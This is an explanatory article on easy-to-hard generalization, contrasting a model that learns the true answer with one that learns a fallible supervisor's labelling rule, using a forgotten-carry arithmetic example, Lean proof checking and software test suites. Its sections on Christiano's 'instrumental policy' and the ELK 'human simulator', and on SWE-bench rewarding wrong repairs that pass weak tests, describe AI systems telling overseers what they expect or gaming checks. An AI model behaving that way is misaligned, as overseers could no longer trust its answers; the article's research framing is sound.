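# Fixed true answers and changing supervisor labels when models generalize from easy to hard problems

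## Two labeling rules that agree on easy problems

Easy-to-hard generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to solve hard problems after training on easier ones. In ordinary training, a supervisor (a person or a weaker model) attaches an answer, called a label, to each of many example problems, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The supervisor labels easy problems correctly but gets many hard ones wrong. A model trained on easy problems could therefore learn to give either the correct answer to every problem or whatever answer the supervisor would give. These two rules produce the same answers on easy problems, but on hard ones a model that learned the second rule repeats the supervisor's mistakes, while a model that learned the first can solve problems the supervisor gets wrong.

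### Why anyone trains on easy problems

Reliable labels are scarcer for harder problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialized physics questions that have objective answers but that people with a PhD, or working toward one, get wrong up to 40% of the time. Even when experts can find the right answer, their time is expensive, so hard examples are scarce. Hase and colleagues took 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college questions in science, mathematics and computing from MMLU, a standard test for language models.

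In 2024, people could still supply the labels for many everyday judgments. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) gave examples such as which of two assistant replies is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Developers could pay people to answer such questions, but Leike expected that to stop working eventually and saw two alternatives. Developers can train AI systems to help the supervisor judge hard cases, which researchers call scalable oversight, or they can train a model on tasks they supervise well and rely on it to generalize to hard ones. In the most extreme version of the second plan, they collect ordinary human feedback and hope the model generalizes well. Leike expected much of the audience to be skeptical but still wanted to run the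 experiment.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same two options for AI agents that do AI safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that training such agents directly on human feedback is not enough, because human approval does not indicate correctness on parts of this work, and an agent that learns from flawed feedback will make mistakes of its own. A developer might instead train the agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, and hope that it can then design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But nobody can measure this transfer directly without some way to grade the harder task.

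*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes supervision that is noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong. Noise is random error, and much of it averages out as the developer collects more labels. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of problem no matter how many labels the developer collects. A supervisor who makes them is in effect following a rule, and a model can learn that rule like any other.

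### Labeling functions and shifts

Some notation keeps the two rules apart. Let X be the set of all possible problems and Y the set of possible labels. A labeling function is a rule that assigns a label to every possible problem, including problems that nobody has posed yet:

f : X → Y

The true labeling function, f*, gives the correct answer to each problem, whoever is answering:

f*(x) = the correct answer to x

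The supervisor's rule, s, gives the label that the supervisor would assign, right or wrong:

s(x) = the label the supervisor would give to x

The supervisor's rule covers hard problems too, even if nobody ever asks the supervisor about one. The problems on which the two rules give different labels form the disagreement set:

D = {x : s(x) ≠ f*(x)}

Two distributions describe where the problems come from. The source distribution is how often each problem occurs in training, and the target distribution is how often it occurs in use:

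P_source(x) and P_target(x)

The support of a distribution is the set of problems that can occur under it:

supp(P) = {x : P(x) > 0}

When training and use differ, the difference can lie in the problems or in their labels. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, separate the two with a pair of standard terms. Under covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input) the mix of problems changes while the label that goes with each problem stays the same:

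P_source(x) ≠ P_target(x) for some x, and P_source(y | x) = P_target(y | x) for every x

Their example is a program that looks for tumors in images of cells. Hospitals use different lighting and stains, so the images vary from one hospital to the next, but whether a cell is cancerous does not depend on the stain. Under concept shift the label that goes with a given problem changes:

P_source(y | x) ≠ P_target(y | x) for some x

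Robey and colleagues point to Colored MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits in which a digit's color depends on its label in a way that varies across parts of the collection. If each picture is described by its color alone, red goes mostly with one label in one part and mostly with another label elsewhere. So a concept shift can also arise from how a problem is described. A task may show covariate shift and concept shift at once. When a labeling function f supplies the labels, P(y | x) is 1 for y = f(x) and 0 for every other label, so a concept shift means that some problem now has a different label.

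### Easy for the supervisor

"Easy" here describes a relation between a problem and a supervisor. A problem is easy if the supervisor labels it correctly:

s(x) = f*(x)

Hard problems are the kinds of problems the supervisor often gets wrong. Some may still fall outside the disagreement set, since a supervisor who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time.

Experimenters usually use stand-ins for this. Hase and colleagues also want "hard" to reflect people's ability to label a problem correctly, but they measure school grade, expert rating, the cognitive skill a question requires, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. For American school science questions, they count grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. For arithmetic word problems, two or three steps are easy and six to eleven are hard. These measures don't establish whether a particular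 supervisor gets the answer right. A competent science teacher may label the grade 8 questions as reliably as the grade 3 ones, in which case both sets are easy for that teacher.

Difficulty for the model is different again. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the recorded answers of thousands of language models on six datasets, using a method from educational testing that scores the questions and the test-takers together. School grade and most other human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with these estimates. The strongest rank correlation was 0.56 (1 would mean the same ordering), between estimated difficulty and answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. On the same set, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. A problem can therefore be hard in the sense used here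 and still be well within a model's ability, and such problems are what make training on easy ones attractive.

### The forgotten carry

A small piece of arithmetic is enough to write both rules out in full. A problem consists of two numbers from 00 to 99, and the question is whether the tens digit of their sum is even. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such problems. Call the tens digits a and b, and the units digits u and v. If u + v is 10 or more, a 1 carries over into the tens column. Let c be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The tens digit of the sum is then a + b + c, minus 10 if that total reaches 10. Subtracting 10 never turns an even number into an odd one, so the truth depends only on the parity (evenness or oddness) of a + b + c:

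f*(x) = "even" if a + b + c is even, and "odd" otherwise

The supervisor always forgets the carry:

s(x) = "even" if a + b is even, and "odd" otherwise

In 34 + 52, the units give 4 + 2 = 6, so nothing carries, and the tens give 3 + 5 = 8. The sum is 86 and the correct answer is "even". The supervisor also gets 8 in the tens column and answers "even".

In 37 + 58, the units add up to 15, so 1 carries to the tens. The sum is 95, and its tens digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the correct answer is "odd". The supervisor leaves out the carry, gets 3 + 5 = 8 for the tens digit, and answers "even".

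The units digits alone determine which problems are easy. If u is 0, all ten values of v avoid a carry; if u is 1, nine do; and so on down to u = 9, where only v = 0 does. So of the 100 pairs of units digits, 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 avoid a carry and 45 produce one. Each pair occurs with 100 pairs of tens digits, which gives 5,500 easy problems and 4,500 hard ones. On every hard problem, the carry adds exactly 1 to the tens column and flips its parity. The two rules therefore disagree on all the hard problems and none of the easy ones, a more regular pattern of error than real supervisors usually show.

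A problem is hard if its ones digits carry, regardless of how hard it looks, so 05 + 05 is hard and 93 + 86 is easy. Counting the labels would not show which rule the supervisor used. Half of the 100 pairs of tens digits have an even sum, so "even" and "odd" are equally common among the easy problems and among the hard ones under either rule.

Suppose a model is trained with the supervisor's labels on problems drawn uniformly from the 5,500 easy ones, then used only on problems drawn uniformly from the 4,500 hard ones. The source and target distributions then have no problems in common. On the hard problems, a model that has learned f* scores 100% and one that has learned s scores 0%. If the problems were instead drawn uniformly from all 10,000, the model that has learned s would score 55%.

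### A short history of the question

In AI alignment research, the distinction goes back at least to a comment by Paul Christiano (2016) on the website Arbital, which discussed an AI system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The designers might hope that the system extends the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intend. Or they might define a burrito as whatever a judging process that people can actually run would identify as one, given enough time. The system then only has to avoid mistakes about the verdict. Christiano felt hopeless about the intended concept and had more faith in building a good enough judge, though he granted that this would require solving several big research problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge. In the notation above, Christiano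 preferred to repair s until the disagreement set is empty.

Christiano returned to this problem in 2021 with *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, which describes a system that performs some task, such as making money, and also answers questions about the world. Its developers train it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that it learns an "intended policy" of answering honestly to the best of its ability. The worry is that it learns an "instrumental policy" of giving whatever answers score well in training, for instance by predicting what a human would say. Christiano had the impression that a large share of people who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to generalize in the intended way.

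A companion post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, called for tests, such as training a language model to translate sentences at a first-grade to eighth-grade reading level and then trying it on college-level sentences. Bilingual speakers would withhold their knowledge during training and use it to grade the results, so the experimenter would know the true answers where the simulated supervisor did not. Christiano thought a strong positive result on the translation task was at most about 50% likely.

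*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) gave the problem its best-known form. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether the diamond is still there. The system could answer as a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out, or as a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the same video would conclude. Both fit the easy training questions perfectly.

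Experiments followed, starting in 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as the supervisor. The small model learned from correct labels on half of the data and then labeled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels, including the mistakes. Leike described this set-up in the 2024 talk. Because the supervisor is a model, an experimenter can compute s on any problem. Working at the same time, Hase and colleagues kept the labels correct but trained models only on easy problems. They found that these models often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. Later results have been mixed. Kordi and colleagues found only limited transfer between distant levels of difficulty, and they suspect that the conflicting results are partly explained by reliance on human judgments of difficulty.

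Research on whether networks can learn algorithms also uses the phrase "easy-to-hard generalization." *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) cites studies from 2021 on and gives the example of training on three-step plans and testing on five-step plans. In *DART* (2026), a problem becomes harder when it grows larger or its statement contains less information. This kind of difficulty depends only on the problem, and there is no fallible supervisor whose rule a model might learn instead of the correct one.

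## Which problems have a true answer that difficulty cannot change

For sums of two-digit numbers, nobody would dispute that a true labeling function exists. For other tasks that developers want help with, such as writing software or giving advice, its existence is an assumption, and it doesn't always hold. The assumption is that the problem statement alone fixes the correct answer. Write d for the level of difficulty from which a developer draws a problem, and k for the supervisor's ability. Then for every problem x and every label y, whatever d and k are:

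P(y is correct | x, d, k) = 1 if y = f*(x), and 0 otherwise

Once the problem is known, its difficulty and the supervisor's ability provide no further information about the correct answer.

This probability depends on the true answer, not on anyone's confidence. The label "not prime" is correct for 8,051 with probability 1 because 8,051 is 83 × 97, even though a person judging at a glance may think the odds are even. The assumption also does not require a method for finding the answer. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops, but each program still either stops or runs forever.

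Some tasks have many correct answers. Both 83 and 97 are correct answers to "Find a prime factor of 8,051", and a theorem can have many valid proofs. The assumption still applies if the problem includes a proposed answer and the label marks whether that answer is correct. "Is 83 a prime factor of 8,051?" has one correct label, and so does "Is this proof valid?"

### What changes the answer and what changes the label

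In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Here, one arrow runs from the problem to the true answer, and the supervisor's label has arrows from both the problem and the supervisor's ability. Difficulty affects only which problems appear, since a developer can ask for easy or hard ones. No arrow runs directly from difficulty or ability to the true answer.

Suppose a supervisor labels the tens digit of a sum "odd" or "even" but forgets to carry. The supervisor gets 85 for 37 + 58 and labels it "even". Teaching the supervisor to carry changes the label to "odd", but the true answer was always "odd" because the sum is 95. If a developer instead replaces 37 + 58 with 34 + 52, the true answer changes to "even" because this is a different problem.

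In the diagram, training feedback depends on the supervisor's label, and no arrow runs from the true answer to the feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw a similar diagram in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* for an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly.

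The same measurements can occur under a sunny or a cloudy sky, so a weather report does not determine whether the sun is shining. In arithmetic, the supervisor sees every digit and can still get the answer wrong. Friedl and colleagues mention that one agent may be better at mathematics or logic than another, but they set this aside and assume that all agents make the best use of their models of the world. Differences in skill are a main cause of supervisors' errors in mathematics, so the diagram needs an arrow from ability to the label.

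### Theorems and axioms

The question of whether a formal statement follows from a given list of axioms meets the assumption as well as arithmetic does. Whether the statement is true can be harder to determine. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Some philosophers think it is still either true or false, while others think there are many equally legitimate universes of sets and that it holds in only some of them.

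A developer can avoid this dispute by including the axioms in the problem and allowing three labels: "provable", "refutable" and "neither". If the axioms are consistent, exactly one of these is correct for each statement. The assumption then holds even though nobody has a general method for finding the correct label.

### Proofs too long to review

A mathematical answer can also remain checkable after human review becomes impractical. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Lean's kernel, the program that does the checking, applies the same rules to a famous theorem as to a school exercise.

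On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so the model could produce papers much faster than mathematicians could read them. The company withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The papers were already wrong when OpenAI posted them, and only OpenAI's verdict, which corresponds to the supervisor's label, changed the next day.

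About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

A much longer proof followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

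The checks took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed 175,187 modules of code, all of which compiled without errors. One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Torres also mentions a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, Alessandro Masullo, that went through ordinary review. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

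A proof checker is still a kind of supervisor, and its rule can differ from the truth. The disagreement set then contains invalid proofs that a faulty kernel accepts. After two rounds of such bugs in August 2026, Lean's creator, de Moura, acknowledged in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have proved very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, applies rules that have been mathematically proved not to lead to a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still make this kernel go wrong, so Lean's developers also translated it into another programming language. A cautious user who runs several kernels would accept an invalid proof only if all of them accepted it.

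Rejection by a checker is much less informative than acceptance. Code may fail the check because the theorem is false, because the proof has a gap, or because nobody has yet spelled out a sound step. A checker can therefore correctly label some problems that human reviewers cannot, and a developer can add those labels to training, but many other hard problems remain unlabeled.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

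Lean checks a proof of a formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, saying that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. No proof of it would pass the checker, so this particular error would surface as soon as someone tried to prove the statement.

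A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced one into the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version uses subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upward. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis examined, 3 + 3 gives the correct sum only for 6. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is provable, but it is a different problem from Goldbach's and has its own true answer.

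Karazoupis meant to mislead, but a formal statement can also fall short without any deception. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper.

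How much people still have to check depends mostly on the length of the statement and its definitions. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the communities could isolate it and use two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups among them. Such cases again need a human supervisor, whose task may itself be hard. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches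 the intended theorem whenever Mathlib does not already state it, and warns that someone can redefine the natural numbers so that an unrelated claim looks like Fermat's theorem.

Whether a theorem is true and whether a written argument for it is valid are different problems. A Lean proof of the right statement shows only that the theorem is true, because an AI system that has to produce code Lean will accept can change the argument along the way. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the proof in the text.

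Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. Their result concerns a procedure that would have to work for every text, so experts can still agree on what a particular sentence means, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Programs and their tests

Whether a program is correct depends on what it is supposed to do. Suppose a program has to return the median of a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it could return 2, 3 or 2.5, since people use all three conventions. Without a specification (a statement of the required behavior), "Is this program correct?" has no answer for such a list. With one, the problem is complete:

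x = (specification, program)

f*(x) = "correct" if the program meets the specification on every permitted input, and "incorrect" otherwise

Usually there are far too many inputs to try, so developers run a test suite, a collection of inputs with the expected result for each. This amounts to one more supervisor's rule:

s(x) = "correct" if the program passes every test in the suite, and "incorrect" otherwise

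If the tests match the specification, a correct program always passes, so the disagreement set contains only wrong programs whose faults the tests miss. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests drawn at random. Rerunning the same tests won't help, because the program will pass them again. Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring an exact error message when the specification leaves the wording open.

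SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI coding agents, has counted wrong software repairs as successful. It gives agents problem reports from real Python projects and accepts a repair if it passes tests taken from the project. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests, and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong repairs that the benchmark had accepted. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human software developers had screened for quality. A model rewarded for passing the original tests would have received full credit for those wrong repairs.

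Better tests shrink the disagreement set but may not empty it. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can cover every input at once, as con-leche's does for the rules of its kernel. However, Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* notes that Lean can guarantee that code does what its formal specification requires, but not that the specification captures what its author wanted.

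### Questions with something missing

A question may be incomplete in a way that matters only on hard problems. For a list with an odd number of entries, all the conventions for the median give the same answer. A developer who tried only such lists would never notice that asking for the median is ambiguous.

In the arithmetic example, suppose a smudge hides the units digits, so that the problem reads "3_ + 5_". The tens digit of the sum is 8 for the 55 pairs of units digits that don't carry and 9 for the 45 that do. If all pairs are equally likely, "even" is correct with probability 0.55. That probability is 1 if the developer draws only easy problems and 0 if the developer draws only hard ones. The correct label for the same visible question therefore changes with difficulty, which the assumption rules out.

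Restoring the missing digits solves the problem, and many practical questions also need missing facts added. Whether a medicine is safe depends on the dose and the patient's other illnesses. A supervisor who leaves these out may still be right about most healthy adults, but the patients for whom the omission matters are likely to be the hard cases. If the question includes the relevant facts, its answer may be fixed even though doctors find the question difficult.

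Experts can disagree about a problem even when it has a true answer. Hase and colleagues say that one thing that can make a problem hard is that people with similar expertise disagree about the solution while agreeing that there is an objective one. Two mathematicians who argue over a proof usually both think that one of them has made a mistake, while people who argue over whether a poem is good may not think that either of them is mistaken.

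### Taste and value

For questions of taste or value, the supervisor's considered judgment may partly determine which answer is right. If someone asks for a room in a color they like, no fact about the paint could show that they should have liked a different one. The causal diagram for such a question, unlike the one for an arithmetic problem, needs an arrow from the person's preferences to the true answer.

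One view is that a fixed standard still exists, and that people approach it imperfectly. David Hume argued in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with delicate perception, practice and freedom from prejudice. Later philosophers proposed similar accounts of morality, in which the right answer is whatever an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve. Applied to an AI assistant's replies, this gives:

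f*(x) = the verdict the supervisor would reach on x with full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning

The actual verdicts of the people who compare the replies are s. Christiano's suggestion has the same structure, since it defines a burrito by what a judging process would conclude given enough time.

The way people correct themselves supports this view. Someone who prefers a well-written reply and then learns that it cites an invented court case will usually say that their first choice was a mistake, not that their taste has changed. But careful reflection may not lead to a single answer. Two people with all the facts may still weigh kindness and frankness differently, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on which argument they heard first. In those cases, "the ideal judgment" defines a single labeling function only once someone specifies whose judgment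 it is and how they should reach it.

The other view is that the standard can change. A newspaper may drop a comma rule that its editors enforced for decades. Those editors were not making mistakes, because the new rule is no closer to an ideal way of using commas. Rules of etiquette and many preferences about how formal an assistant should sound work much the same way. If the standard changes between training and use, the correct label for the same sentence changes too. This is a concept shift even relative to the true labels.

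A developer can restore a fixed answer by adding the date and the relevant community to the problem. For example, the question "Does this sentence follow the newspaper's style guide of 2020?" will have the same answer in 2040. But if all the training examples come from one year, they don't show how the correct label depends on the date.

The two views conflict most on moral questions. When a society comes to condemn something it used to accept, a defender of the fixed standard will say that people have discovered an error, and an opponent will say that their values have changed. The first treats the change in labels as a correction of s, while the second treats it as a change in f*. More labels from the same people would not settle the disagreement, since both sides agree about what those people said.

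Many everyday judgments combine a question of fact with a question of preference. A summary of a report may give the wrong sales figure and also be too chatty for the person who requested it. The figure is wrong no matter who reads the summary, but another reader might like the tone. A single score for overall quality mixes the two. Separate labels let the developer treat accuracy as having a fixed true answer and record whose preferences the tone label reflects.

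## Why the same shift is covariate shift for the truth and concept shift for the supervisor

When a task has a fixed true answer, moving from easy to hard problems changes which problems come up but not the correct answer to any of them. The supervisor's labels go wrong along the way, so the same move can also look like a change in the labels. Three sets of labeled problems show where the two descriptions come from:

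| Labeled set | Problems drawn from | Label | Forgotten-carry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy data | P_source | f*(x), which equals s(x) | 34 + 52, "even" |
| Hard data with true labels | P_target | f*(x) | 37 + 58, "odd" |
| Hard data with supervisor labels | P_target | s(x) | 37 + 58, "even" |

Only the mix of problems changes between the easy data and the hard data with true labels. The rule f* gives every label in both sets, so this is covariate shift. When the supervisor labels the hard data instead, the mix changes in the same way, but those labels no longer come from f*. If the easy labels count as correct answers, the labeling rule also changes between the easy and hard problems, which is concept shift.

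*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as typical when the cost or difficulty of obtaining an example strongly affects the chance that it enters the training set. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of social scientists, who can survey students at their own university more easily than prisoners. A developer who trains on easy problems makes a similar selection on purpose. Whether the supervisor labels a problem correctly depends only on the problem, so leaving out the hard ones doesn't change the labels of those that remain.

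Researchers have not used these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one that defines it as a change in the label given the input, the opposite of the usual meaning. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, note that some authors call any change of distribution a concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" more strictly than this reference does. For tasks in which the input determines the label, they require the mix of inputs to stay the same while the labels change. If both change, they classify it as another type of shift, which in 2012 they considered impossible to solve.

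Under the strict definition, the concept shift lies between the two sets of hard data, which contain the same problems with different labels. Its size is the share of the target distribution that falls in the disagreement set:

P_target(D) = P_target(s(x) ≠ f*(x))

This share is 1 if the developer uses the model only on sums that carry, and 0.45 if all 10,000 sums are equally likely. The move from the easy data to the supervisor's labels on hard problems is then a covariate shift followed by a strict concept shift.

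### The supervisor's rule is fixed too

One objection to this description is that the supervisor did not change between the easy problems and the hard ones. It never carries, which does no harm on an easy problem like 34 + 52 because there is nothing to carry. Its rule s is a single function defined on all 10,000 sums, and for each sum x the probability of the label s(x) is 1 both in training and in use. By the definition, the supervisor's labels therefore undergo only covariate shift.

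*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) states that if the input determines the label, every target distribution is related to the source by covariate shift. This applies to any labeling function, even an arbitrary one. For example, someone could toss a coin once for each of the 10,000 sums, write down "even" or "odd" depending on the result, and use the list as a labeling rule. Moving from easy to hard sums would be covariate shift under that rule too.

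The same thing happens when the supervisor is a model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the set-up of Burns and colleagues, in which a small model supervises a larger one, by having the small model label images from a distribution it was not trained on. One test moved from ordinary ImageNet photographs to versions with 19 types of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the larger model was less accurate than the small one. The small model had finished training before it labeled any corrupted images, so its rule stayed the same and only the images changed.

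The objection also shows that the order of the steps matters. Suppose the developer replaces f* with s while still working with easy problems. No label changes, because the rules agree there. The developer then replaces the easy problems with hard ones and keeps s. This path consists of a covariate shift alone, yet it starts and ends with the same data as the path through the true labels on hard problems. How much the rule has changed depends on which problems the developer averages over:

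Average over the easy problems: P_source(D) = 0

Average over the hard problems: P_target(D) = 1

Earlier learning theory uses both averages to measure concept shift, according to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), and one known error bound uses the smaller of the two.

So the objection is correct about the definition. Anyone who still calls the change a concept shift must mean something more specific by "concept", "problem", or "supervisor".

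### When the truth stops fitting the labels

The concept can be the rule that the developer thought the easy labels followed. A developer who sees 34 + 52 labeled "even" will probably take the label to mean that the tens digit of the sum is even. The supervisor also labels 37 + 58 "even", but the sum is 95, whose tens digit is odd. That label is correct only if "even" now means that the two tens digits being added have an even sum. This is well described by one of the older definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, a change in how the classes are defined.

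On this reading, whether the shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which rule the developer starts from. If a developer took the easy labels as a record of the supervisor's opinions, s would still fit the supervisor's labels on the hard problems, and the true labels would seem to follow a new rule. Both rules fit the easy data equally well, so the developer has to choose between them based on what they want to know. Someone who asks whether a proof is valid usually wants to know about the proof, so f* is the natural starting point. But a company that wants to predict how its human graders will vote has good reason to start from s.

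The choice between true labels and supervisor labels affects how developers interpret a drop in scores. If a model has learned f* and the supervisor grades it on hard sums, its score falls from 100% to 0%. The supervisor may conclude that the model failed to generalize, even though all its answers are correct. A model that has learned s keeps its perfect score.

### When no problem occurs in both sets

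The definition of concept shift compares labels for the same problem in training and in use. In the forgotten-carry example no problem occurs in both, so there is nothing to compare. Any two rules f₁ and f₂ can then be joined into one:

g(x) = f₁(x) if x is in supp(P_source), and f₂(x) if x is in supp(P_target)

For instance, g could give the true answer on every easy sum and "odd" on every hard one. It would correctly label 34 + 52 as "even" and wrongly label 15 + 05 as "odd", since that sum is 20. g is still a single function even though it follows different rules for easy and hard sums, so moving from easy to hard sums under g is covariate shift. Joining the truth on easy problems to the supervisor's labels on hard ones gives s.

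The condition that the same problem keeps the same label therefore rules nothing out when the two distributions don't overlap, as when a model is trained only on easy problems and used only on hard ones. Tasche points out that a shared rule always exists in such cases but that nobody can learn it completely from the source, and sets them aside as having little theoretical interest.

The probability of a label given a problem also has no definite value if the problem can never occur. Hard sums never occur in the source distribution, so one could redefine the source rule on all of them without changing the probability of anything in the source data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) therefore defines the shift at a single point only for inputs that can occur in both distributions.

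Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use the same restriction to divide a drop in performance into parts. They compare the labels over a shared distribution, which gives each input x a weight proportional to

P_source(x) P_target(x) / (P_source(x) + P_target(x))

If the model is used only on sums that carry, this weight is zero everywhere and there is no shared distribution. If it is used on all 10,000 sums, the shared distribution is uniform over the 5,500 easy ones. When the supervisor grades a model that has learned f*, the model's score falls from 100% on the easy sums to 55% overall. The method attributes all 45 points of the drop to problems that never occurred in training and none to a change in labels, because the rules agree on every shared problem. This is a fair account of the data, but it can't show that the new errors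 are the supervisor's rather than the model's.

Chen and Xia compare labels on nearby problems, so the source and target don't need to share any problems. They match the source distribution to the target distribution so that the total distance between matched inputs is as small as possible, then average the difference between the labels of each pair. In the forgotten-carry example, the result is far from the original idea. Suppose the distance between two sums is the total of the differences between their digits. The tens digits are distributed in the same way among easy and hard sums, so the matching with the smallest total distance changes only units digits. For example, it could match 37 + 52 = 89 with 37 + 53 = 90. In every such pair, the true labels are opposite while the supervisor's labels are the same. The measured concept shift is therefore 1 for the truth and 0 for the supervisor,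 leaving aside a small smoothing term that makes the matching unique.

The measure shows how much labels differ between similar problems, which helps predict the errors of a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs. But a single rule can score high on it if a small change to the problem changes the answer, as a carry does in addition problems, so that result doesn't mean that the truth changed.

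### The same problem under different conditions

Concept shift is plainer when the same problem receives two different labels. Suppose the supervisor remembers to carry when given a minute per sum but forgets when given five seconds. Then 37 + 58 gets "odd" in the first condition and "even" in the second. If the developer allows a minute for each easy label and five seconds for each hard one, the supervisor's rule has changed. Replacing an expert with a weaker supervisor has the same effect.

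Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call this supervision drift. With k and k′ for two sets of conditions, it occurs when

P(y | x, k) ≠ P(y | x, k′)

They distinguish it from the usual idea of concept drift, in which researchers assume the labels represent a stable truth. Here the labels are indirect measurements, and how they are produced can change while the truth stays the same.

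A developer can check for this kind of shift by giving the supervisor the same problems under both conditions. Difficulty alone does not produce it. A supervisor who spends exactly one minute on every problem may have enough time for the easy ones and too little for the hard ones, but the label still depends only on the problem. Even when conditions do change, the concept shift disappears if the problem description includes them. The supervisor's label for "37 + 58, with five seconds to answer" is always "even", so s(x, k) is again one fixed function.

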